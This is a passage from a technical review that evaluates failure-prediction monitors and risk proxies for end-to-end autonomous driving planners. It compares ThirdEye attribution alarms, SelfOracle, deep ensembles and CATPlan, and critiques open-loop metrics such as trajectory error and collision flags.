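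Stocco and colleagues tested the alarm in the Udacity simulator, where the car drives at a constant 30 miles per hour and fails if it leaves the track. DAVE-2 had learned to drive in sunshine. It drove 21 laps in extreme conditions, such as snow at night, and 30 laps in milder rain, fog or snow. Deliberately damaged versions of the network drove another 20 laps in sunshine. The damage imitated real development mistakes, such as mislabelled training data or a badly chosen learning rate. The 71 laps produced 349 failures, about two-thirds of them from the damaged networks.

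The comparison system was SelfOracle, a 2020 monitor that also uses an autoencoder but applies it to the camera images instead of the maps. Each cell in the next table gives precision (the share of alarms that were correct), then recall (the share of failures caught), both averaged over alarms one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Cause of failure | Frame change | Mean intensity | Map reconstruction | SelfOracle |
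|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather or darkness | 30% / 100% | 39% / 90% | 27% / 89% | 23% / 87% |
| Moderate weather | 34% / 96% | 44% / 78% | 34% / 98% | 23% / 98% |
| Damaged network | 69% / 100% | 82% / 100% | 69% / 100% | 48% / 74% |
| Average of the three | 44% / 99% | 55% / 89% | 44% / 96% | 31% / 86% |

The frame-change score caught almost everything, at a cost of about five false alarms for every four correct ones. In extreme weather there were more than two false alarms for each correct one. Stocco and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade, because a false alarm annoys the driver while a missed failure can be dangerous. They therefore rank the monitors by the F3 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ but gives recall much more weight:

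$$F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P+R}$$

A monitor with 30% precision and 100% recall has an F3 of 81%, so this score forgives a lot of false alarms.

The paper reports that ThirdEye's best scores beat SelfOracle's average F3 by 49% (85% against 57%). Part of that lead seems to come from an error in the results table. The table lists SelfOracle's F3 in extreme conditions as 33%, but the listed precision of 23% and recall of 87% would give about 68%. The same F3 values also appear for another version of SelfOracle, even though its precision and recall are different. Correcting the 33% to 68% would raise SelfOracle's average to about 69% and reduce ThirdEye's lead to about 25%.

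### What the alarm detects

ThirdEye presents the scores as measures of the network's confidence. But the scores may simply change in response to unfamiliar weather or a damaged network, and the test can't easily distinguish these simpler explanations from low confidence before a failure.

How much the results show depends on how the study counted false alarms. Stocco and colleagues write that they measured false positives on normal laps, but also that they measured precision in abnormal conditions. If false alarms were counted only on sunny laps, a sensor that detects only falling snow would get a perfect score on the snowy ones. Its alarm would sound throughout every snowy lap, catching every failure there, and never in sunshine, yet it could not distinguish a dangerous second in the snow from a safe one. To rule this out, the test would have to count alarms as false on snowy stretches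 where the car stayed on the track.

Map reconstruction and SelfOracle both use an autoencoder and differ mainly in whether it rebuilds the attribution map or the image itself. In extreme weather they performed similarly, with 27% precision and 89% recall for map reconstruction and 23% and 87% for SelfOracle, as one would expect if both were detecting unusual weather. In moderate weather, using the map improved precision but not recall.

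The map's advantage was largest for the damaged networks. SelfOracle caught 97% of their failures one second ahead but only 54% three seconds ahead, probably because the camera image looks normal until the car begins to leave its lane. The frame-change score caught essentially all of them at every interval. This shows that the map contains information about the network that the camera image does not. However, the alarm threshold came from a healthy network, and a damaged network may produce different maps from a healthy one even when it is driving well. Stocco and colleagues explain the steady recall similarly, saying that these cars always have relatively high internal uncertainty, which eventually leads to a failure.

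An alarm that detects a damaged network has limited use in a car on the road. The 20 damaged networks failed about 230 times in ordinary sunshine, or 11 to 12 times per lap, so a manufacturer would discover such a fault in one test lap without computing an attribution map. The damaged networks are meant to stand in for a subtler problem, a network that drives well almost everywhere but has learned too little about some rare kind of scene. An alarm for that problem has to react when the rare scene appears, not whenever a particular network is driving.

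One published example suggests that ThirdEye can sometimes warn of a failure before it happens. A damaged network misses a right-hand bend and drives straight off the road. The frame-change score spikes above the threshold a few seconds earlier, while SelfOracle reacts only after the car has left the track. If such spikes are common before failures and rare elsewhere on the same laps, the score can be used to predict individual failures as well as to identify a damaged network. Counting the alarms per lap, with and without a failure nearby, would show whether this is the case.

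Mean intensity, which ignores location, is not the only score that is hard to connect with the scatter hypothesis. The published formula for the frame-change score ignores location too, because an average of differences equals the difference of the averages:

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\big(h_{t,p}-h_{t-1,p}\big) = \bar{h}_t-\bar{h}_{t-1}$$

In this formula, $P$ is the number of pixels, $h_{t,p}$ is the value of pixel $p$ in frame $t$, and $\bar{h}_t$ is the mean intensity of the whole map. If all the weight moved from the lane lines to the trees without changing its total, the score would be zero. The software may compute the score differently, since the paper describes all its scores as strictly positive and this formula can give negative values. If it takes the absolute value at each pixel before averaging, the score responds when weight moves, but it still doesn't distinguish a move towards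 the trees from a move towards a pedestrian.

The direction of the mean-intensity score is also puzzling. Stocco and colleagues expect fainter maps before a failure, yet ThirdEye raises its alarm when the score is high. If maps did get fainter, this alarm should have missed most failures, but it caught 89% of them. One possible explanation is that the software rescales every map so that its brightest pixel equals 1, as some attribution software does. A rescaled map of 100 pixels in which 10 pixels have the value 1 and the rest are zero has a mean of 0.1. If the weight scatters so that one pixel has the value 1 and 50 have the value 0.5, the mean rises to 0.26. High intensity would then indicate scatter, and the result would support the hypothesis. Without rescaling, high intensity means that the steering has become more sensitive to small changes in the image, which is a different kind of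 warning that doesn't depend on where the network is looking.

### Networks that disagree

There are more direct ways to measure a network's confidence than reading it from an attribution map. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared two of them with ThirdEye and SelfOracle on the same sets of simulated laps. Stocco and Tonella had worked on both older systems, so the study is not an independent replication, but they had no obvious reason to make their own earlier work look bad.

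A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same design, each trained from a different random starting point. All of them receive the same image, and the variance of their answers serves as the risk score:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\hat{y}_n-\bar{y}\big)^2$$

where $\hat{y}_n$ is the steering angle from network $n$, $\bar{y}$ is the average angle and $N$ is the number of networks. Suppose five networks answer 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1 degrees on a sunny road. Their average is 2 degrees and the variance is 0.4. On a snowy road they answer −8, 3, 12, 0 and 5 degrees. The average is 2.4, almost the same as before, but the variance is about 43. The networks learned the same behaviour for familiar roads, while nothing in their training forced them to agree about snow.

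Dropout sampling gets a similar effect from a single network. It runs the network many times on one image, switching off a random selection of units each time, and measures how much the answers vary. The best version switched off 5% of the units and used 32 runs.

Grewal and colleagues tried five alarm thresholds and reported each method's results at its best threshold. The table gives averages over extreme weather, moderate weather and damaged networks.

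| Monitor | Intended false alarms in normal driving | Precision | Recall | F3 | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye (frame change) | 5% | 24% | 88% | 66% | about 260 |
| SelfOracle | 1% | 60% | 79% | 75% | 12.8 |
| Dropout sampling, 32 runs | 1% | 37% | 92% | 76% | 13.6 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.1% | 78% | 94% | 90% | 2.5 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 0.1% | 96% | 94% | 94% | 17.7 |

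An ensemble of five networks caught more failures than ThirdEye, even with the ensemble's threshold set for one-fiftieth as many false alarms. The ensembles did well at all five thresholds, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain this lead. Grewal and colleagues tested many more versions of the ensembles and of dropout sampling than of the older systems, which would have favoured the new methods, but every ensemble size they reported had a large lead over ThirdEye.

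ThirdEye also performed worse than SelfOracle overall, reversing the result from 2022. It remained better for damaged networks, catching 95% of failures to SelfOracle's 57%. In moderate weather it was much worse: it caught 75% of failures, but with about seven false alarms for each correct one (12% precision).

ThirdEye's average precision fell from 44% in the 2022 evaluation to 24% in Grewal and colleagues' evaluation, with the same score and the same 5% threshold. It fell for every type of failure. The 2022 evaluation had counted one second of driving as a fixed 15 frames. Grewal and colleagues changed this definition because different computers had recorded the laps at different frame rates. They also list 265 failures, where the earlier paper listed 349. They say the new definition changed the size of the results for both older systems. If so, ThirdEye's precision is quite sensitive to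 a detail of the evaluation that has nothing to do with driving.

The corrected timing also helps show whether the alarm responds to weather or to an approaching failure. On the moderate-weather laps, the weather's type and strength stayed constant, so a pure weather detector should do equally well one second and three seconds before a failure. ThirdEye's recall was 87% at one second, 75% at two and 62% at three, so something in the maps must have changed in the final seconds. But the recall of SelfOracle, which uses only the camera picture, also fell, from 98% to 91% to 62%, so the most likely cause is that the view becomes unusual as the car drifts towards the edge of the track.

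Grewal and colleagues retrained DAVE-2 for the ensembles and kept only networks that could drive several laps without a mistake, so on the damaged-network laps the ensemble seems to have consisted of healthy networks scoring images from a drive that a damaged network controlled. Their disagreement can show that the car has reached a position where networks that drive well would produce different commands, but it can't measure the damaged network's confidence. Consistent with this, the five-network ensemble's recall on these laps fell from 100% at one second to 81% at three. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants an alarm, but it weakens the case for attribution. ThirdEye had access to the failing network and still had a precision of only 43% on these laps, while the five outside networks had 100% precision and a recall of 92%, close to ThirdEye's 95%.

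The running times are for a CPU, without a graphics card. Grewal and colleagues report that ThirdEye was 105 times slower than ensembles, and the 260 milliseconds in the table assumes that they mean the ensemble of five. Part of this gap is unavoidable because SmoothGrad needs 20 forward and 20 backward passes for each map. A backward pass usually takes about as long as two forward passes, so one map takes roughly as long as 60 forward passes, while the ensemble needs five. That would make ThirdEye 12 times slower, so most of the remaining difference probably comes from the software, which could be improved.

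### Reading the planner's internal features

A small ensemble of DAVE-2 networks is easy to run because each network takes up only about 5 megabytes. A six-camera planner such as UniAD is much larger, and running five copies in a car would take about five times the computation and memory. Attribution is also hard to run at this scale because each masking-based map takes minutes. A third approach adds very little computation because it uses features that the planner has already computed while planning its path.

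Many end-to-end planners are trained with a collision loss, a penalty for planning a path that runs into or too close to an annotated object. CATPlan, a small module from 2025, learns to estimate this loss from two sets of the planner's internal features, those behind its forecasts of other road users and those behind its own path. The loss itself can't be computed in the car, where there are no annotations, so the estimate serves as the collision risk.

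Its developers tested it in closed loop on *NeuroNCAP* (2024), which builds its scenes from real drives. A neural network learns what a recorded street looks like, then renders it from positions the original car never occupied, with other vehicles placed in the simulated car's path. The encounters follow the style of Euro NCAP, the European crash-safety programme. This setting is more relevant to collision warnings than an empty track in the Udacity simulator, where the only failure is leaving the road.

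The baseline for CATPlan rated the risk as high when the car's planned path crossed a path that the planner itself forecast as likely for another road user. CATPlan improved on this baseline by 54.8% in average precision. This score is computed by ranking moments from highest to lowest risk, taking the precision at each real collision, and averaging these values. In the set of five plans from the introduction, the two collisions ranked first and third, where precision was 1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83. Average precision is a stricter score than AUROC when collisions are rare. With a hundred copies of each safe plan, the second collision drops to rank 102 and the average precision to 0.51, while the AUROC stays at 0.83.

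The 54.8% improvement in average precision is relative, so it could mean a rise from 0.2 to 0.31 or from 0.5 to 0.77. In the first case, most highly ranked moments would probably be false alarms. The baseline can't have scored above about 0.65, because average precision can't exceed 1.

It makes sense that internal features would do better than the forecasts. A forecast reduces the planner's information about a vehicle to a few probable paths, while the features may still contain signs that the vehicle is hard to see or behaving oddly. But if the planner has not detected a pedestrian, the features, like a faithful attribution map, may contain no trace of her. An ensemble could do better in this case if one of its networks detected her and planned a different path.

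ThirdEye sets its threshold using only normal driving, whereas CATPlan needs annotated drives and a planner that produces enough near-collisions for the loss to vary. Yang and colleagues' risk score also needs recorded errors, so it is more natural to compare it with CATPlan than with ThirdEye. CATPlan and the risk score could use the same nuScenes drives.

No published study seems to have compared attribution statistics with an ensemble or an internal-feature monitor on the same multi-camera planner. Yang and colleagues found gains over scene controls, but object counts and the car's speed are probably weaker baselines than features the planner itself uses. For lane keeping, the five-network ensemble did better than attribution maps on recall, precision and speed. For a planner like UniAD, an attribution monitor would have to catch collisions that CATPlan misses, or give fewer false alarms,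 to justify the extra computation for its maps.

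## Are trajectory error and predicted collision good measures of danger?

The main evidence for attribution statistics on six-camera planners uses two risk proxies, ADE and the predicted-collision flag. Tests against these proxies can validate a statistic only as far as the proxies measure danger. If large trajectory errors are often harmless, a statistic that predicts them may reveal little about danger.

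Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the proxy. If $a$ is the statistic's correlation with the proxy and $b$ is the proxy's correlation with danger, the statistic's correlation with danger lies between the two values of

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

The rule also holds for Spearman correlations, which are ordinary correlations between ranks. Yang and colleagues found $a \approx 0.3$ for ADE. With $b = 0.5$, the possible correlation with danger ranges from −0.68 to 0.98, so it is almost unconstrained. Even with $b = 0.9$, the range is −0.15 to 0.69, and it excludes zero only when $b$ is above about 0.95. The extremes are unlikely in practice. If the statistic is linked to danger only through the proxy, its correlation with danger is roughly $ab$, or 0.15 for $b = 0.5$. No published study seems to give $b$ for single plans on nuScenes.

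### What the two proxies count

A plan with a smaller ADE can be more dangerous than one with a larger ADE. For example, plan A follows an empty lane but runs 2 metres ahead of the human driver at every point, so its ADE is 2 metres although it harms nobody. Plan B matches the human's speed but runs 0.6 metres further to the side and hits a cyclist, with an ADE of only 0.6 metres. A statistic that predicted ADE perfectly would rank A as riskier, and an engineer who reviewed only the plans with the largest errors would probably never see B.

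ADE also counts any departure from the human's path as error, even when the alternative is valid. A human driver might pull out around a parked van and cover 8 metres in three seconds, while the planner waits for a larger gap. The last point of the plan is then 8 metres off, although waiting may be safer. Guan and colleagues list this penalty on valid alternatives as one structural reason why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree.

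The predicted-collision flag ranks A and B correctly, as long as the car's planned outline overlaps the cyclist's box. But passing a cyclist with 5 centimetres to spare counts the same as passing with 2 metres, and touching a traffic cone at walking pace counts the same as hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h. The check also covers only the planned points, which are half a second apart. At 10 metres per second, the car moves 5 metres between points, more than the length of a small car, so a pedestrian can stand in the path without setting off the flag.

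Because the other road users keep to their recorded paths, the flag can both raise false alarms and miss real dangers. If the planner brakes for a child whom the human driver passed, the recorded car behind may drive through the braking car and set the flag. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a missed danger, in which a car changes lanes narrowly in front of another. The lane change looks safe if the other car keeps to its recorded path, but in real traffic that driver might brake hard or swerve.

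The usual software for checking collisions adds further errors. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that the software keeps the car's outline facing its original direction throughout the plan. After a quarter turn, the outline of a car 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide is therefore 1.1 metres too short at each end and 1.1 metres too wide on each side. The usual formula also averages over the plan's six points, so a plan that hits something only at the last point counts as one-sixth of a collision.

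Li and colleagues corrected both faults and counted a plan as a collision if any point overlapped an object. By this rule, 1.27% of the three-second plans from the released version of UniAD collide. Yang and colleagues define their flag by the same rule, so they may have had about 75 collisions for UniAD rather than the 19 implied by its benchmark rate of 0.31%. With 75 collisions, the uncertainty in their AUROC would be roughly ±0.06, still wider than the ±0.04 they report.

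Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, ran the collision check on the human driver's own paths and found another fault. The check counted about 2% of them as collisions, although the car had hit nothing. The software draws objects on a grid of half-metre squares, so a close pass can look like an overlap. With 0.6-metre squares, the share rose to 3%. Planners' published collision rates are far below 2%, so the benchmark software presumably drops the moments when the human's path fails the check. If so, it discards many of the closest passes in the data, the moments that matter most for safety.

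Papers also calculate these measures differently. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) notes that the code for VAD, a planner from 2023, computes both distance error and collision rate differently from UniAD's code. One convention uses the distance error at three seconds, and another averages the error over all the points up to three seconds. For the example plan in the introduction, the first gives 1.7 metres and the second gives 0.7 metres.

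### Good scores without cameras

The strongest criticism of open-loop tests on nuScenes is that a planner can do well on them without sensing its surroundings. Zhai and colleagues trained a small network, AD-MLP, on 21 numbers that encode the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network received no camera images and no information about other road users.

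AD-MLP's average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD and 1.03 metres for UniAD. The collision rates were 0.19% for AD-MLP, 0.14% for VAD and 0.31% for UniAD. Zhai and colleagues calculate that the difference in collision rate between AD-MLP and VAD is two or three plans out of 4,819. They call AD-MLP, their own planner, an impractical toy, and conclude that the scores may not show which planners are better.

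The command input gives the network a hint about the path it has to predict. Following common practice, Zhai and colleagues set the command to "left" or "right" whenever the human's car ends up more than 2 metres to that side within the next three seconds. Adding the command to the other inputs lowered the error from 0.35 to 0.29 metres. Adding velocity and acceleration had a larger effect, lowering the error from 0.97 metres with past positions alone to 0.35 metres.

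Li and colleagues repeated the experiment without the past positions, which they considered a possible leak, and scored all planners with the same software. They added a third measure, the share of plans that cross the edge of the road. The table gives their averages over one, two and three seconds.

| Planner | Distance error | Collisions | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going straight at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
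| Network with the car's motion and command only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.66 m | 0.62% | 1.72% |
| UniAD with collision-avoiding correction | 0.77 m | 0.51% | 7.83% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with six blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD with its speed input set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

The network without cameras matches VAD on trajectory error and nearly matches it on predicted collisions, but it crosses the road edge more often. UniAD's optional correction, which moves the path away from other vehicles, reduces predicted collisions by about a fifth but makes road-edge crossings more than four times as common. A proxy can therefore improve while the driving gets worse. The new measure, road-edge crossings, can also mislead, because a planner that treats the car as stationary plans to stay in place and rarely crosses an edge.

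With blank images, VAD's plan is an average of 0.46 metres from the human's path, compared with 0.37 metres when it can use the images. The two plans therefore differ by at most 0.83 metres on average, so a masking-based attribution map of VAD would explain fairly small movements. Yang and colleagues tested UniAD, not VAD. The released version of UniAD receives the car's motion in the module that builds its bird's-eye view. Removing that input raised UniAD's error from 0.66 to 1.03 metres, which fits the finding that ego speed predicted UniAD's errors better than the maps did.

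nuScenes also has little variety. Li and colleagues classify 73.9% of its data as driving straight ahead, and 87% of the evaluation samples carry a "go straight" command. Their own simple camera-based planner had a predicted collision in 0.92% of three-second plans on straight stretches and 4.84% on turns. With turns making up 13% of the samples, about 44% of the collisions would occur on turns. A detector that only recognised turns would then have an AUROC of about 0.66 for predicted collisions, in the same range as most of the single attribution statistics in Yang and colleagues' study. The planners differ, so this doesn't show that the maps were detecting turns, but it shows how far such a detector could get.

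These critiques were mainly about ranking planners by their average scores. Yang and colleagues instead used the proxies to rank plans from one planner. ADE could identify UniAD's worst plans fairly well even if it were useless for choosing between UniAD and VAD. But the examples of plans A and B and the faults in the collision check apply to both tasks.

### Do open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving?

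If open-loop errors indicate danger, planners with smaller errors should drive better when they control the car. Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern in published results. For closed-loop performance, they used driving scores from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator.

For seven planners, Wang and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of −0.36 between distance error and driving score, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always goes with better driving, but the seven pairs of values they list give −0.14. Without TCP, the worst planner on both measures, the correlation becomes +0.37, so the planners with larger errors tend to drive better. Seven planners are too few to distinguish any of these values from zero.

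Safety-related open-loop scores correlated much better with the driving score. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, takes a four-second plan from a recorded moment and checks whether the car would avoid causing a collision, stay in the drivable area, keep a safe time to collision, make progress and ride comfortably. Across eight planners, NAVSIM's combined score had a correlation of 0.90 with the driving score. Among its components, progress had a correlation of 0.83, staying in the drivable area 0.71, time to collision 0.59 and avoiding collisions 0.45.

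The weak result for collisions is less serious than it looks, because all eight planners avoided at-fault collisions in 97.8% to 99.5% of cases, which left little difference to measure. The driving score is also an imperfect measure of danger. Under one of the two scoring protocols, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.50 and driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.70, so two penalties for slowness lower the score slightly more than hitting one pedestrian does.

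SafeDrive, a cautious planner, has the best collision score in NAVSIM but only the fifth-best driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to slowness penalties, but they say they took the eight driving scores from the other protocol, which reports slowness separately. Something else may have lowered its driving rank, such as getting stuck in traffic or chance, since repeated runs of the same planner can differ by about 5 points.

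Comparing versions of one planner removes many design differences. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 training checkpoints for each of two versions of the same planner. Checkpoints that made more progress in the open-loop test drove better in closed loop, but those with better open-loop collision and time-to-collision scores drove worse. *iPad* suggests this is because the recorded road users don't react. Comfort also correlated negatively with the driving score, probably because many Bench2Drive scenarios require hard braking.

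Trajectory error may be a better measure on harder recordings. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five planners on more varied driving than nuScenes contains. AD-MLP, which uses no camera and had benefited from nuScenes' straight roads, came last in both open and closed loop. But VAD had the smallest open-loop error, while UniAD drove best in closed loop, with a success rate of 47%.

The most favourable evidence comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports that, across a series of models of increasing size, both open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell steadily as training computation increased. It concludes that open-loop performance "can serve as a good proxy" for closed-loop performance. This is good evidence for a developer deciding whether to train a larger model of the same kind, but weaker evidence about danger at a given moment,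 because more computation can reduce both quantities even if the remaining large errors and failures occur in different situations.

None of these comparisons gives the value of $b$ for single plans. The earlier result on simulated drives comes closer because it compares drives by the same planner. In that result, drives that ended in a collision had plans closer to the human path, so their ADE was lower, whereas a good measure of danger would have been higher.

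### The case for recorded drives

Open-loop tests still have advantages. Their recordings contain real images and real traffic, including situations that are hard to simulate convincingly. Li and colleagues acknowledge this in the paper that criticises the nuScenes scores. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that the tests are inexpensive and reproducible, but treats their scores as auxiliary indicators because they miss accumulating errors, interaction and recovery. Closed-loop results also depend on the controller that turns the path into steering and on the simulator's physics, so the planner isn't always the cause of a crash.

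Attribution research has another reason to keep using recordings. Attribution maps depend on image details, so a simulator's textures and lighting may change a map's entropy even when the driving situation is the same. A statistic that works only in simulation would be of little use in a real car. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting at least one score from real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other road users react. For an attribution statistic, agreement between the two would be much more convincing than a high score on either one.

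Better open-loop proxies are also available. The minimum gap between the car and other road users would reveal near misses, and a check for road-edge crossings would detect the failure that UniAD's correction introduced. Weighting each predicted collision by impact speed would account for severity. Yang and colleagues could compute all of these from their existing plans without making new attribution maps.

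### Testing against risk later in the same run

In *Learning to Explain While Planning* (September 2026), Ye, Lv and colleagues use events that occur after the planner acts instead of hypothetical collisions. Their planner reports how strongly each of six driving rules bears on its current path. The rules cover collisions, lane boundaries, the speed limit, physical feasibility, comfort and progress. The study provides no direct evidence about attribution maps, because its attributions are to rules instead of image regions, and its planner receives the positions of road users and a map instead of camera images. However, its test is closer to the kind needed to study danger.

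Each rule has a cost that is near zero when the path satisfies the rule and grows smoothly as the violation gets worse. For collisions, the violation is the required clearance minus the actual clearance. The required clearance is half a metre, plus the distance the gap closes in 0.8 seconds, plus a braking distance. Two vehicles approaching each other at 4 metres per second need 5.7 metres, so the cost registers a near miss long before any outlines overlap. The attribution to rule $i$, which Ye and colleagues call its pressure, starts from

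$$g_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\,\lVert \nabla_X J_i \rVert^2}$$

where $X$ is the planned path, $J_i$ is the cost of the rule and $D$ is the number of values that describe the path. A high pressure means that a small change to the path would change the cost a lot. Ye and colleagues rescale these values and train a small extra network to estimate them while the planner runs, which takes about 8 milliseconds.

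Ye and colleagues then ran the planner in closed loop on nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded drives, with road users that react. At each moment, they paired the estimated pressure with the matching risk over the next two seconds for collisions and eight seconds for the other rules. They measured these risks from the simulated vehicles' behavior and did not use them in training. They fixed the thresholds and time windows before looking at the attribution results.

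The next table gives results for the main validation set. Spearman correlations are computed within each run and then averaged across runs. The last column shows how much more often risk followed the 10% of moments with the highest pressure than it followed moments in general.

| Pressure | Later risk | Moments with risk | Spearman | Increase in top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Contact with a road user | 2.4% | 0.16 | 1.6 times |
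| Collision | Short time to collision | 4.1% | 0.16 | 1.6 times |
| Lane | Close to or over the boundary | 49.3% | 0.23 | 1.3 times |
| Speed limit | Speeding | 6.9% | 0.30 | 1.9 times |
| Progress | Falling behind on the route | 47.1% | 0.32 | 1.6 times |

Averaged over all the risks, the correlation was between 0.18 and 0.21 on the three test sets. The interval for contact runs from 0.08 to 0.25, so the association is probably real but small. Violations of feasibility and comfort were too rare to judge, occurring in at most about 0.1% of moments.

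Differences between drives can't explain these correlations within runs, though they could explain the pooled results of Yang and colleagues. Ye and colleagues also shuffled the pressures in time within each run, and nearly all the correlations fell to almost zero. This is a weak control because shuffling destroys any gradual trend, so the correlation would also fall for two quantities that both just happen to rise towards the end of a run. A more informative test would check whether collision pressure predicts collisions better than it predicts speeding.

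Ye and colleagues also report an average precision of 0.51 for contact, which they compare with the 2.4% of moments that carry the risk. This comparison makes the score look more impressive than it should, because they averaged it only over eligible runs. Those runs probably each contained at least one contact, so their share of risky moments must be much higher than 2.4%. The 1.6-fold increase is a more realistic measure of the benefit.

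The time window starts at the current moment, so a collision already in progress counts as later risk. A score that detects only present violations could therefore do well without giving any advance warning. Starting the window one second later would fix this.

It is also unclear how much the attribution adds. The cost grows roughly with the square of a violation, so its gradient grows roughly in proportion to the violation. The pressure is therefore close to directly measuring how badly the planned path breaks the rule, which probably has some relation to what the car did next. Ye and colleagues argue that the gradient better reflects how the rule would change the path, but they do not report how well the plain cost or the predicted time to collision forecasts the same risks.

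## Do the maps point at the hazard that matters?

A better risk proxy can show whether an attribution statistic changes before a dangerous event, but not whether the map highlights the cause. Highlighting the cause is called hazard localisation, and it is hardest when the hazard doesn't affect the planner's output, because a faithful map then gives that hazard no weight.

Only someone who already knows about a hazard can tell that the attribution map has missed it. Suppose a street contains 40 road users and a good plan would depend on four of them. The planner overlooks one of the four, a cyclist about to turn across its path. The map marks the other three and leaves 37 road users unmarked. It is right to leave 36 of them unmarked, and nothing in the map distinguishes the cyclist from those 36. An engineer could compare the map with an independent list of hazards, drawn up by a person or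 a separate detector. The list would identify the cyclist as a hazard, and the map would add the useful fact that the planner had not taken her into account.

### Traffic signs that leave the path unchanged

In a 2026 project at Carnegie Mellon University, students edited objects into a planner's camera images to find ones that it ignores. They tested RAP, an end-to-end planner trained using rasterised scenes (simplified drawings of recorded traffic). They inserted speed-limit signs, school-zone signs and stop signs, then compared the planned path before and after each edit. They measured the change as the mean distance between the two paths divided by the car's speed, so a shift of 0.75 metres at 7.5 metres per second counts as 0.1 seconds. At every speed they tried, the traffic signs moved the path no more than a control edit without a traffic sign.

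The students then examined the encoder, the part of RAP that turns images into features, by reducing those features to their main components. The patterns were visibly different with and without a sign. They conclude that RAP detects the signs but its planning stage doesn't use them, because the rasterised scenes leave signs out. If so, a faithful attribution map would leave the stop sign blank, while a map drawn from the encoder's activity might highlight it and give false reassurance. The project didn't compute attribution maps, so neither prediction has been tested.

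The evidence that the signs don't affect RAP's planned path is stronger than the evidence that its encoder recognises them. Almost any visible object will change an encoder's features, so the comparison doesn't show that RAP's encoder can tell a stop sign from an advertisement. A linear probe trained to name the type of sign would test that. An unchanged path is most clearly a mistake at a stop sign. It isn't always one at a speed limit sign, since a car moving at 3 metres per second is already below most limits. The students don't say how many sign scenes they used, and a small sample could hide a moderate effect. They also compared single plans without letting the car drive on, so the results can't show whether RAP would have reacted later, when the sign filled more of the image.

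In their pedestrian test, they inserted jaywalking pedestrians into 144 scenes at each speed and counted a success when the path stopped before the pedestrian. At 3 metres per second, stopping was physically possible in every scene, but RAP succeeded in 49%. At 7.5 metres per second, it succeeded in 8%. It stopped more often for groups than for single pedestrians (29.5% against 12.8%) and reacted more to large debris than to small. A faithful map of RAP is therefore most likely to omit small hazards, which are also the hardest for a person to notice in the images.

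RAP also receives the car's acceleration as an input. When the students set this to −2 metres per second squared (braking), the success rate at the lowest speed rose from 49% to 97%. They take this as evidence that the failure isn't perceptual. But a car at 3 metres per second that keeps braking at that rate stops within 2.25 metres, whether or not anyone is in the road, so RAP may have just continued the braking in its input. Giving it the same acceleration in the unedited scenes would show how often it stops when nobody is in the road.

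A blank area would be more informative if the planner's design kept unmarked objects from influencing the path. *Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020) describes a Waymo planner that partly does this. The planner takes a top-down drawing of the scene, weights its features by attention, and compresses the result into a short vector. Nearby vehicles and pedestrians can influence the path only through this vector, while the road layout reaches the planner separately. Kim and Bansal point out that an earlier design passed the whole scene to the planner alongside the attended objects, so its path could depend on things the attention map left out.

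Even with Kim and Bansal's design, an unmarked area on the map doesn't prove that the planner ignored what is there. Each feature summarises a wide area of the drawing, so information about an unmarked cyclist could enter through a marked location beside her. Separating roads from vehicles also depends on the top-down drawing, which keeps them in different layers. Kim and Bansal consider this separation infeasible for planners that work directly from camera images, where roads and vehicles share neighbouring pixels.

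### The right action for the wrong reason

If RAP stopped only because it was already braking, that would be an example of causal confusion, in which a network trained by imitation relies on a cue that accompanies the right action but isn't the reason for it. The term comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the human brakes, so the network can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian the human is braking for. It imitates the recordings well, but on the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

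Two probabilities separate the cue from the reason:

$$p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) \quad \text{and} \quad p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on}))$$

Ordinary imitation training fits how often the human brakes in recordings where the brake indicator light is on, which is nearly always. If someone switched the light on by hand, the human would brake no more often than usual. De Haan and colleagues show that a network must learn this second frequency to remain reliable once its own actions determine what it sees. Recordings alone generally can't provide it, so they either ask an expert what to do in selected situations or let the network act and measure the results.

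Extra information can therefore make a network score better in an open-loop test but drive worse. de Haan and colleagues reprint results from a driving simulator that compare networks with and without access to the car's past positions. The network with the history predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better). When it drove, it needed 2.9 interventions on average against 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the network with the history also did worse on the other driving measures. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem when the misleading cue is the previous action.

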